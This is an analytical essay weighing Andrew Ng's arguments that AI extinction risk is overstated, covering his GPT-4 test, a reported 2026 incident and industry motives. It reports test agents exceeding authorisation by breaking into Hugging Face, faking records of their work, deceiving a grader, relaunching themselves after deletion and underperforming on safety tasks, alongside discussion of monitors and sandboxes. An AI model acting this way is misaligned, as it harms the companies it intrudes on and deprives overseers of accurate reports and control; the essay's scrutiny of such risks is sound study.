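In 2015, Ng's main reason for not working on the danger was that it was too early. That is much harder to argue if AGI is 30 to 50 years away. The aliens in Stuart Russell's story happen to give the same notice. A student who was 20 in 2023 would be between 50 and 70 when AGI arrived.

Expecting AGI sooner should also raise the estimate of extinction risk this century, other things being equal. Someone who raises the chance of AGI by 2100 from 2 per cent to 80 per cent would have to think AGI forty times less likely to cause extinction to keep their overall estimate the same. Ng has published no figure for either probability, so we can't tell whether he made such an adjustment, but in September 2026 he still called the extinction warnings science fiction, as Constantin reported. If he now expects AGI within a lifetime, he needs some other reason to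 dismiss them.

Ng's 2023 Stanford talk suggests that his argument rests on gradual progress. He said the idea that AI might barely work one day and become superintelligent overnight was "just not realistic", and he expected progress to be slow enough to leave "plenty of time" for oversight. His Mars argument in 2015 was that there was nothing useful to do yet, whereas in 2023 he argued that people would be able to handle the problem as it developed. The later argument can hold even if human-level AI arrives in 2053 or earlier, as long as progress is gradual.

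In the same talk, though, he said he would rather make AI "go as fast as possible", because more intelligence would help humanity deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids. That is a real benefit, but faster progress shortens the time he was counting on.

### Does extinction require AGI at all?

One of the two dangers Ng had heard about in 2023, a person using AI to make a bioweapon, clearly doesn't require AGI. The AI would need to be very good at biology, but it wouldn't need unrelated skills such as driving.

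A takeover would require more, but probably still not every human ability. Suppose AI matches the best people at hacking, persuasion and AI research in 2032, and learns to drive a truck through a jungle in 2060. Under Ng's definition AGI arrives in 2060, but a system that could improve itself and break into other computers would have existed for 28 years. The date that matters for safety is when AI gains the dangerous abilities. Those are only some of the tasks on Ng's list, so AI would have them by his date for AGI at the latest, and could have them much earlier.

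A sceptic can reply that a takeover would need the abilities that AI still lacks. People would fight back in ways the system had never seen, so an AI that learns slowly would probably lose. And an AI that killed everyone before robots could mine, build and repair would soon have no electricity. These are good reasons to think weak robotics offers some protection against an AI that wants to keep running. It offers no protection against a person who releases a pathogen, and less against an AI that can pay or trick people into doing its physical work until it has robots.

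## How does he answer the argument that AI could escape human control?

Ng argues that controlling AI is an ordinary engineering problem. Developers build a system, find out how it misbehaves and fix it, and he expects this to work for AI as it has for aircraft. In 2023 he supported this view with an informal test of GPT-4. In 2026 he defended it after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers without being told to.

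### The GPT-4 trial

Ng described the trial in December 2023, a week after the Senate forum, in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he had "tried to get GPT-4 to kill us all" and was happy to report that he had failed. GPT-4 lets users give it functions, which are actions the model can trigger. Ng gave it a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war. Then he told it to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans were their biggest cause. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never triggered the war and instead took other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

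Business Today's *Google Brain cofounder says he tried to get ChatGPT to kill humanity* (2023) reported that the model had refused to produce a plan to wipe out humanity. Judging by the letter, Ng asked it to lower emissions, to see whether it would kill people to do so, and never asked for such a plan.

The trial tested a version of the paperclip story, in which a machine pursues a harmless goal so literally that people die. As in his Senate statement, Ng thought that models had already learned to avoid harm, and he credited much of this to training on human feedback. He again thought there was a "vanishingly small" chance that an AI would accidentally wipe people out while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal.

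The trial is evidence against the idea of a literal-minded machine, because GPT-4 didn't need a special rule saying that nuclear war is an unacceptable way to cut emissions. But one informal trial can't show much more. If a failure never occurs in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3 per cent after a hundred tries. Ng doesn't say in his letter how many tries he made. He also gave the model a single, clearly labelled catastrophe to avoid in a short exchange, which is much easier to recognise than harm that builds up over days of work through steps that each look minor. And he typed the goal himself, whereas most of the worry is about goals that a system picks up during training.

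His conclusion also assumed that a model which knows an act is wrong won't do it. This assumption had a bad summer in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. They published their report on 26 August. According to MINT Research, which summarised the report, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about how the test would be graded. They feared a check for cheating that OpenAI never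 ran. They also knew that the break-in went beyond their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. At most six agents considered telling a human, and none did. Most of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

Ng responded in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?*, published in his newsletter, The Batch, on 18 September 2026. He saw no "step up in the risk of human extinction" compared with a few months earlier. He thought the biggest change was in what AI could do in cybersecurity, which people should take seriously but which would not end the world. He blamed the incident largely on bugs in OpenAI's monitoring and in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs tests. He said the right response was fixing the bugs and improving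 the monitoring, "not pausing AI".

He also thought the press had made too much of the number of agents, since he had about 1,300 processes running on his laptop as he wrote. He's right that 1,200 is not an alarming number in computing. The number was even lower for the attack itself. He called reports of an attack by 1,200 agents "technically accurate", but METR's figure was about 700. But the programs on a laptop don't organise themselves into a project nobody asked for. At OpenAI, one agent became the main organiser and sent an estimated tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents accepted near-certain failure at their own tasks to help the others.

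Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, told NBC that an author of the incident report had called the incident roughly halfway to a full AI takeover, a second-hand remark reported in The Indian Express' *We need to slow down* (2026). *Halloween 2026* (2026), an unsigned article in Ng's newsletter, The Batch, answered that the agents' collective effort had one narrow goal, passing a test. Both descriptions could be fair. The agents showed coordination, persistence and concealment, abilities that a takeover would need, but nothing in the accounts of METR's report suggests that they wanted power for its own sake.

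The same article says that the agents recognised the break-in as unethical "and forged ahead anyway". This is a problem for Ng's 2023 reasoning, because knowing the rule did not stop them from breaking it. It doesn't overturn the narrow result of his trial, since an agent that will hack a company to pass a test might still refuse to start a nuclear war. But he now needs further evidence to conclude that a model won't do something because it knows the act is wrong.

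### "Technology just doesn't work that way"

Ng returned to the incident at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 22 October. He called it a set of "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit. He had used much the same phrase on Bloomberg TV in September. He credited OpenAI and others with now taking agent security much more seriously. He dismissed talk of extinction because, he said, "technology just doesn't work that way".

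This is historically true. No technology has wiped out the people who made it, although nobody would be left to report it if one had. But history is a weaker guide to AI agents, because earlier machines didn't choose their own steps towards a goal. Ng also said that it made no sense to "ascribe AI with a soul", which is similar to his argument in 2015 that AI would have to become sentient before it turned on people. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July didn't need a soul to do so.

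When he discussed jobs at the same summit, he gave a different kind of reason, that AI "just doesn't work that well yet", according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*. If that is also what keeps people safe, the protection will wear off as AI improves. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, had made this point at the previous year's summit, as NDTV Profit's *NDTV World Summit 2025* (2025) reported. He cited an estimate that AI gets 5 to 12 per cent of queries wrong, and said that errors accumulate over long tasks. At 5 per cent per step, a 50-step plan has about an 8 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Thompson thought this weakness had protected people from autonomous scams that run for days. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents kept a shared project going for about four days.

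Calling control an engineering problem identifies who should work on it, but not how hard it is or whether they will finish in time. A bridge across the Atlantic would be an engineering problem too. Constantin noted that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and major accidents, as risks that the most capable models may pose. Lawmakers saw no contradiction between fearing a loss of control and asking engineers to prevent it, though they can be wrong about a danger.

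Ng's most developed argument in New Delhi was a comparison with aviation. "We can't control airplanes perfectly," he said, but people had repeatedly found and fixed problems until they could control aircraft pretty well. "We are now in the middle of that process with AI." This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect control, but it answers the fear of extinction only if AI resembles aircraft closely enough in a few specific ways.

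### Are the failures survivable and visible?

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one left plenty of engineers alive to study it. Suppose a technology has to go through N serious failures before it becomes safe, and each has a chance q of being beyond recovery. Then

P(getting through) = (1 − q)ᴺ

For aircraft, q is zero as far as humanity is concerned. If N is 100 and q is one in 10,000, humanity's chance of survival is 99 per cent. If q is one in 1,000, the chance is about 90 per cent, and if q is one in 100, it is 37 per cent. Ng plainly thinks that q is close to zero for AI, but the other side disputes this, and a comparison with aircraft can't establish it.

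He has a better argument available, which is that small failures will come before large ones. The July break-in, for example, frightened people but was small enough to recover from, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off much of the public debate, also used the term, writing that such warning shots had made it more feasible for American AI companies to agree on a slower pace, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

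Learning from small failures stops working if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to escape control. The July agents attacked at the first opportunity, even though this did not raise their scores, and left a long trail of messages. That is mild evidence for Ng's view, although a system that waited would be harder to catch and so less likely to appear in the record.

Crashes are also hard to hide, but AI incidents have not been. From late May through June, other OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. The public only heard about it in early September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known for many months. Going by the dates, it can't have been much more than three, but an AI company can train and release another model in that time. NPR also reported that independent researchers had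 found further incidents that they said OpenAI had known about and kept quiet.

Companies have since become more open. OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents in September, according to Last Week in AI (2026), and says it has notified dozens of organisations that its agents affected. But Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk worked on OpenAI's premises with its permission, whereas an airline doesn't decide whether anyone may investigate a crash. They investigated seven agreed questions, and OpenAI had the right to redact their report, though they said it cut nothing important. Cotra later argued that this kind of access shouldn't depend on a company's goodwill. Ng could agree without changing his position, since he had already called for auditing and transparency in 2023.

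### Does the machine work against its inspectors?

A crack in a wing may be hard to find, but an AI agent can also try to hide what it has done. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work. The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had faked part of the record. All of these were small tests, and no agent managed to rewrite an earlier part of its own transcript. The agents were trying to fool an imaginary grader, not the people at OpenAI. Still, the investigators relied on those transcripts, so a successful forgery would have misled them whatever its purpose.

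The investigators also needed AI to help read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were extremely long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the swarm. These agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and sounded too confident. METR could not rule out that the model had lied to the investigators or deliberately misled them. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who is worried about AI risk and writes a widely read newsletter, reported in *AI #194* that the newer GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Aviation has no equivalent problem, because nobody uses one aircraft to inspect another.

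Ng would do better to compare AI with computer security or accounting, where engineers and auditors have always had to deal with opponents who hide what they are doing. Both fields show that engineering can still work against an opponent, but their record is much worse than aviation's. Hackers still get into well-defended companies, and auditors miss large frauds. Society copes because it can absorb the losses, so the argument still depends on whether every AI failure will be survivable.

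The inspectors may also be getting better tools. In October researchers claimed that individual units inside neural networks mostly have a single, readable meaning, and that people could label them. If this holds up, an inspector could look at what is happening inside a system and rely less on what it writes. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the initial reactions were excessive, but he called the claim excellent news that made his estimate of the difficulty "substantially lower". His view is useful support for Ng because Mowshowitz fears the worst from AI.

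### Do engineers learn faster than the machine changes?

AI models change much faster than aircraft. Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967, so engineers have had decades to find its faults, and most of what they learned about one aircraft applied to the next. OpenAI, by contrast, introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, withdrew the model's planned successor later that month and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

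A simple model shows why the pace matters. Suppose each new version brings n dangerous faults, and engineers repair a share r of all open faults before the next version arrives. The number of open faults just after each release, F, then settles where

F = n + (1 − r)F, so F = n / r

If each version brings 10 faults and engineers repair half of the open ones in time, F is 20. If versions arrive so quickly that engineers can repair only a fifth, F is 50. The engineers work hard and fix real problems in both cases, and the backlog is larger in the second only because they have less time. Knowing that people are making repairs therefore doesn't tell us whether they are keeping up.

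This is close to Coxon's own argument. He told NPR that AI systems are improving very quickly, that "we don't yet know how to safely control them", and that we don't know whether anyone will solve that in time if the race continues. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that safety techniques had to keep pace with capabilities, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but added that they might not.

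Ng's best reply is that many repairs made for one model also work for the next. A sandbox without a route to the internet contains this year's agents and may contain next year's. According to The Batch's Halloween issue, Anthropic cut all its internal tests off from the live internet until it could rely on its monitoring, and OpenAI said it had done the same for its riskier research environments. OpenAI also has monitors that track a model's reasoning. It had not used them on the July tests, and it said they would have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance. OpenAI would probably have had time to prevent the incident if it had used a defence it already had, which is the kind of mundane explanation that Ng's view predicts.

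However, these repairs are mostly to the sandbox. OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour partly to training that had reinforced cheating, and a better sandbox doesn't change what an agent does when it finds a gap. Mistakes in the security firm Irregular's test setup also let models from Google and Meta reach the internet. Google's models guessed or found passwords for three companies' systems, though Google says they stopped each time before finishing. Claude models got into three organisations during other tests. When agents from several companies exploit the gaps they find, the fault is unlikely to lie only in one company's test setup. METR's investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's repairs would hold.

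OpenAI's next attempt suggests that the training is harder to fix. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that the company had to pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably do what its developers intended. This can support either side, because the fault was still there two months after the break-in, but OpenAI did what engineers are supposed to do by finding it before release and not shipping the product.

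It is also a small pause, and aviation uses pauses too. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019, and the American regulator did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Ng could say that they grounded one model and left the rest of the industry flying, whereas some of his opponents want to stop all frontier development. That difference is real, but his comparison still supports holding back a particular system until someone has fixed it, so he can't use it to rule out pauses in general.

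Mowshowitz noticed something similar in Jensen Huang, who also regards AI safety as an engineering problem and expects the companies to solve it. When asked to suppose that they can't, Huang becomes much more cautious, because he is used to chips, which have to work every time. Someone who takes the engineering view seriously should be willing to say what happens if the engineers fail.

### Who is responsible for the hammer?

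In New Delhi, Ng also compared AI to a hammer. He said nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, so people should "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible". He warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it".

Ng is right that talk of rogue agents can serve as an excuse. OpenAI chose the training, set up the tests and left its monitors off, and such talk can make those decisions sound like events nobody controlled. Moody, who takes the incidents seriously, also called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

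But someone can be responsible for a thing without being able to control it. A hammer goes where someone swings it, whereas nobody at OpenAI aimed the agents at Hugging Face. A closer comparison is a man who keeps a tiger. If it gets out and mauls a neighbour, the law in many places holds him liable even if he was careful, because tigers are dangerous and people can't fully control them.

Liability would give companies a reason to be careful about ordinary accidents. It works less well for the largest ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. Ng's principle is a sensible rule for cases like the July break-in, and people who fear extinction could support it too, but it doesn't help us judge how likely extinction is.

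### What would count against him?

Ng came closest to naming a finding that would change his mind when he discussed bioweapons in the December 2023 letter. He had seen no evidence that AI greatly speeds up a whole attack. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, under which speeding up a step that takes 10 per cent of the effort still leaves at least 90 per cent. (This assumes that the attacker could do every step without AI. If he couldn't do one of them, help with that step would matter far more.) But Ng accepted that developers might need to remove secret or hard-to-find information from the training data if it emerged that models were giving it away.

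That condition and the response to it are clear, but they concern people misusing AI. He sets no similar condition for loss of control in that letter or in his reported remarks in New Delhi. This is a weakness in his position, because people can describe any failure they survive as an engineering problem, and nobody would survive an extinction to describe it. Unless he says in advance what would count against the engineering approach, each new incident can only confirm it.

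It isn't hard to suggest some candidates:

| What to watch | Would support Ng | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents per million hours of agent work | The rate falls as models improve | The rate rises with capability |
| Faults that developers say they have repaired | They stay repaired in later models | They return in new forms |
| Monitors that developers have switched on and trust | They catch agents early | Agents get past them unnoticed |
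| Attempts to shut agents down | Agents stop | Agents keep running or restart themselves |

In the first row, the rate of incidents matters more than the count. If incidents double while the use of agents grows tenfold, the rate per use has fallen by four-fifths, which is the kind of progress that made flying safe. The July break-in doesn't settle the third row, because OpenAI's monitors were off. It is relevant to the last row, since The Batch's Halloween article says the agents built programs that relaunched themselves when someone deleted them. Hugging Face still locked the agents out, so this was far from an AI that nobody can stop.

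The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study had such a test, which was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Ng could adopt it without changing his current estimate.

His opponents should have to do the same. Someone who treats every failure as a sign of worse to come, and every success as a sign that the system is behaving well only for now, has also made their view impossible to test. Mowshowitz did better when he lowered his estimate of the difficulty after the October claim about neural networks.

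## What does he say moves people who warn of extinction?

Ng thinks many of the loudest warnings about extinction come from people and companies with something to gain. He says that AI companies use fear to attract investors and to win laws that hold back cheaper rivals, and that campaigners and commentators use it to get attention or money. He has said this since 2023, usually adding that some of the people who worry are sincere.

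### The charge against large tech companies

He put it most bluntly in an interview with the Australian Financial Review on 30 October 2023, the same week as his Halloween letter. He said some large tech companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). He was mainly defending open-weights models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them.

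At least one report made the interview sound harsher than it was. ReadWrite's *Google Brain founder* said Ng called the idea of extinction "massively, colossally dumb". In the longer quotation that SiliconANGLE printed, he applied those words to "policy proposals that try to require licensing of AI". Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) summarised him as saying that the companies were lying about some risks, and VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* put "lying" in quotation marks and attributed it to him. He may well have used the word, but it doesn't appear in any of the full sentences that these reports quote from him. LeCun agreed with Ng about the companies, but wrote in a post that VentureBeat also quoted, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some tech leaders were genuinely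 worried but wrong.

Ng favoured some regulation of AI, including rules that would make large companies more transparent. But he disliked the direction many governments were taking, and ReadWrite quoted him as saying that people would be "better off with no regulation than what we're getting".

Ng published two lists of incentives that autumn. In the Halloween letter in The Batch, he wrote that individuals gain attention and speaking fees, non-profits raise money to fight "the phantoms that they've conjured", and legislators attract campaign contributions by acting tough on tech companies. In his statement to the Senate that December, he kept the individuals and non-profits but left out the legislators. He listed large companies first, saying they want rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

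### Hinton's reply

Hinton objected on X the day after the interview. He wrote that Ng was calling the idea of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy", and gave his own departure from Google as a counterexample: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." He had given much the same reason when he left that spring, writing that he wanted to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", according to Reuters' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023).

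The word "conspiracy" was Hinton's; Ng had accused some companies of stirring up fear for profit, and he wrote that same week that he didn't doubt the sincerity of many worried people. Hinton could be one of those people without contradicting Ng's accusation. Still, Hinton's departure from Google counts somewhat against the idea that talk of extinction is good publicity. If Google had expected to benefit, Hinton would have had less reason to think he had to leave before he could speak freely. Ng could reply that companies like warnings only when they control the message, and that a famous employee who speaks for himself is a liability.

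VentureBeat quoted a comment Ng wrote on the day of Hinton's post, saying his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks would help lobbyists get regulations that suppress open source. This fear explains why he thought the companies' motives mattered, but the comment doesn't address Hinton's reason for leaving Google.

LeCun came closer to an answer when he told Hinton that both Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because bootleggers took over the Sunday trade. In LeCun's version, Hinton can be honest while a company profits from what he says.

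But Hinton and Bengio also asked for something large companies would not want. A week earlier, they and 22 other experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Ng and Hinton remained friends despite the argument, and Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

### The Halloween letter of 2024

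Ng returned to motives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, where he wanted to explain why people who know a lot about AI still warn of extinction. Some blogs that repost it date it to 2025, but it must be from 2024, because he calls the 2023 letter "last year's Halloween edition".

He added several incentives to his earlier lists. He said some entrepreneurs had used the supposed danger to interest investors, since technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Companies and politicians can present themselves as saviours, and anyone who persuades lawmakers to regulate AI can then sell help complying with the new rules. He cited a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, a California bill, as an example, but didn't name the person.

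He also described how people can come to warn of extinction without being dishonest. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives praise or attention, and says something stronger next time. Psychologists have found that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said before, so after a few such steps it becomes hard to back down.

He then qualified all of this, writing that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess" and that he would rather argue about what a policy would do than about why someone supports it. He wrote that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

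That is good advice, although he gave it at the end of a letter mostly about motives. He was polite not to attack anyone by name, but this makes his accusation against "some people" impossible to rebut. Someone he named could show their financial accounts or explain what they stood to lose.

### Do some companies gain from fear?

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. It can work through compliance costs. If a licence costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue may be happy to pay, because that is only 0.05 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on the licence.

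Open-weights developers also can't see how strangers use their models and can't recall copies. If a law makes them responsible for misuse, some will stop publishing. An analyst quoted in TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* warned that such rules could discourage contributors to open-source projects. Fewer free models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, because customers won't pay much for a model if they can get a similar one free.

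Fear can also support high prices. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (The Batch, May 2026), Ng noted that many software companies charge $100 to $1,000 per user each year. If customers believe that an AI system can replace an employee who earns $100,000, a price of $10,000 starts to look reasonable. He thought AI labs told stories about mass unemployment partly for this reason, and that extinction was the most extreme of these stories. In 2017 he had complained that talk of evil AI was covering up the loss of jobs, but by 2026 he thought AI labs were exaggerating both the danger and the job losses.

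Some evidence suggests that companies have acted on these incentives. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the US government to consider banning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. At the Las Vegas event in August 2026, Ng said that the companies that had warned of extinction were now lobbying for laws to "crack down on open-weight models", as Buntz reported. But OpenAI based its case against DeepSeek on Chinese state influence and security, so that case isn't evidence that the company used fear of extinction to gain an advantage.

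SB 1047 is a better test, because it was the kind of law Ng thought large companies wanted. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let California's attorney general sue if violations led to serious harm. Ng opposed it. He feared it would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and he had long objected to regulating a general technology instead of its uses. In his Senate statement, he had compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He wrote that someone could put either a 100-horsepower or a 2-horsepower motor into a dangerous medical device, so the law should regulate medical devices.

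OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. If the largest companies had been spreading fear to get such a law, most of them passed up a good opportunity. Ng could say that they wanted a different law, one they had written themselves, but he would then need to specify which laws they want, because otherwise his theory would fit whatever they do.

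The companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's venture firm have funded a political group that fights strict AI laws. According to Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which supports regulation. In September 2026, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg both rejected a general slowdown, Asianet Newsable reported in *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. A slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Huang sells. In the same article, the investor Steve Eisman agreed with Ng, saying AI companies knew they had no protection from competitors and were trying "to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

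Companies short of money might even welcome a slower race. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, spending huge amounts of borrowed money and struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. A product that sounds powerful would help them sell shares, and an agreed slower pace would ease the pressure to borrow and build.

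In Las Vegas, Hinton acknowledged the complicated financial incentives, but he expected companies mostly to resist regulation, as tobacco companies had. He said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is like a car's brakes, when it is more like the steering wheel.

So Ng is right that some companies can sometimes gain from fear. It is harder to tell whether that is why they warn of extinction. A law restricting open-weights models can have cynical supporters, but people who sincerely worry about bioweapons also have a reason to support it, because users can strip out a model's safeguards and nobody can withdraw the model after its release.

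### Did anyone coordinate the warnings?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that received 150 million views. On 17 September, Ng told Bloomberg TV that he had been "quite dismayed over the past two weeks", according to NDTV. He said the industry had stirred up such fears earlier in the AI boom, apparently to gain publicity and shape regulation. "This wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes," he added.

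This could mean that many people with similar incentives said similar things, or that somebody organised them. Constantin thought Ng was describing a campaign, and wrote that The Next Web's own reporting had found imitation instead. Tech workers had copied the format of Coxon's post as a joke, replacing the line about extinction with something absurd. That explains how the format spread, but it doesn't rule out that somebody planned a few of the serious posts.

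In the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, Wang alleged on 29 October that effective altruists had made "a premeditated effort" to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. Wang's evidence includes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and Wang traces their leaders and funders to the movement.

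Getting 1,300 people to sign the same letter certainly took coordination, but organising a petition is ordinary politics and doesn't mean that the signatories were insincere. Some of the other connections are weak. One of Guidelight's leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. But he worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX collapsed in November 2022. The other leader had worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is unlikely to train people who want to stop it.

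Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the campaign contributors of two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July. US law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so such rankings usually combine donations from employees and political committees. They show that people at Anthropic support these politicians, but not that anyone introduced a bill in exchange for donations. One of the two, Ted Lieu, had been calling for AI regulation since early 2023.

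One would expect these links in a small movement whose members know each other and share funders. Showing that the September warnings were planned would require different evidence, such as an agreed script or a payment that depended on a resignation.

The resignations suggest that publicity isn't the motive, since people who want publicity for a company don't usually quit and accuse it of recklessness. Besides Hinton and Coxon, a researcher left Google DeepMind in September and warned that time was running out. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

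Mowshowitz, who quoted O'Callahan in his newsletter that autumn, argued more broadly that companies using fear as marketing would not silence the employees who were most afraid. For its published interviews about extinction, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had mostly found former employees to talk to, because AI companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject. His argument works well against the idea of one large campaign, but less well against the idea that executives want to do the warning themselves, in terms that make their own company look responsible. Amodei published his call to pace AI development within days of Coxon's resignation, and he could have been both sincere and aware that the timing suited him.

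### Why a motive doesn't make a warning false

If a man who sells fire alarms tells you that the wiring in your house is dangerous, his profit motive is a reason not to take his word for it. But that motive doesn't show whether the wiring is safe, so the sensible next step is to have it checked.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if there is danger) / P(warning if there is none)

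If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its warning leaves the odds of extinction unchanged. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger, and a profit motive alone doesn't make that true. If Ng is right about motives, he has a reason to ignore what companies say about extinction, but he needs other arguments to show that extinction won't happen.

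A resignation can carry more information, because people give something up when they quit. Suppose a researcher would quit with a probability of 5 per cent if what she saw at work was alarming, and 1 per cent if it wasn't. Her resignation multiplies the odds that she saw something alarming by five. But under the same assumptions, each colleague who saw the same things and stayed multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so about forty of them would cancel out her resignation. People who point to those who quit should also count those who didn't, though many may have stayed for the salary or because they hoped to make the company safer.

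Even then, her resignation is mostly evidence of what she believes. Sincere people are often wrong, and they can all make the same mistake if they learned from the same few books. Ng's remark that arguments should stand on their merits applies to her as well as to the companies.

### Does the same test apply to Ng?

His views mostly suit his business interests. AI Fund's start-ups can build on free models, and a law that made open-weights models scarce would raise costs for many of them. In the 2024 letter he encouraged people to be open about their motives and declared himself "strongly pro open source". He did not mention AI Fund there, though disclosing an investment is more informative than stating a principle. He did say in the 2023 letter that Kira Learning was in AI Fund's portfolio.

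But Ng also sits on the board of Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most loudly. If those warnings help Anthropic raise money or keep out competitors, Amazon gains too. His criticism of AI companies therefore can't be predicted from his business roles alone.

The psychological process Ng describes in his letter could also apply to him. He made the Mars comparison in 2015, became known for it, and has had an audience for his scepticism ever since. Someone in that position may find it hard to say that the danger now looks greater. Nobody can tell from outside whether this has happened to Ng, just as he can't tell whether praise has made a particular researcher more alarmist.

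None of this shows that Ng is wrong. Anyone who dismisses the warnings because companies profit from them would have to dismiss his reassurances for the same reason.

### Had the argument been beaten back?

In March 2026, Ng wrote about what he called the "anti-AI coalition" in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He accused organisations of surveying the public to find messages that would turn people against AI, which lobbyists, politicians and companies could then spread for their own purposes. He compared this to oil companies' treatment of nuclear power. He said they had spent years spreading fear of it, which held back its use and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution.

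His main evidence was a large study by "a UK group", which he had found through the AI Panic blog. The letter doesn't name the group in its text or give any figures, sample size or wording from the study. By his account, the researchers tested several alarming messages and found that warnings of human extinction had "largely failed". He said warnings about AI in warfare and damage to the environment had more effect, and those about lost jobs and harm to children moved people to act. He wrote that "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years before and that "our community beat it back". In May he wrote that fears of extinction had lost their power.

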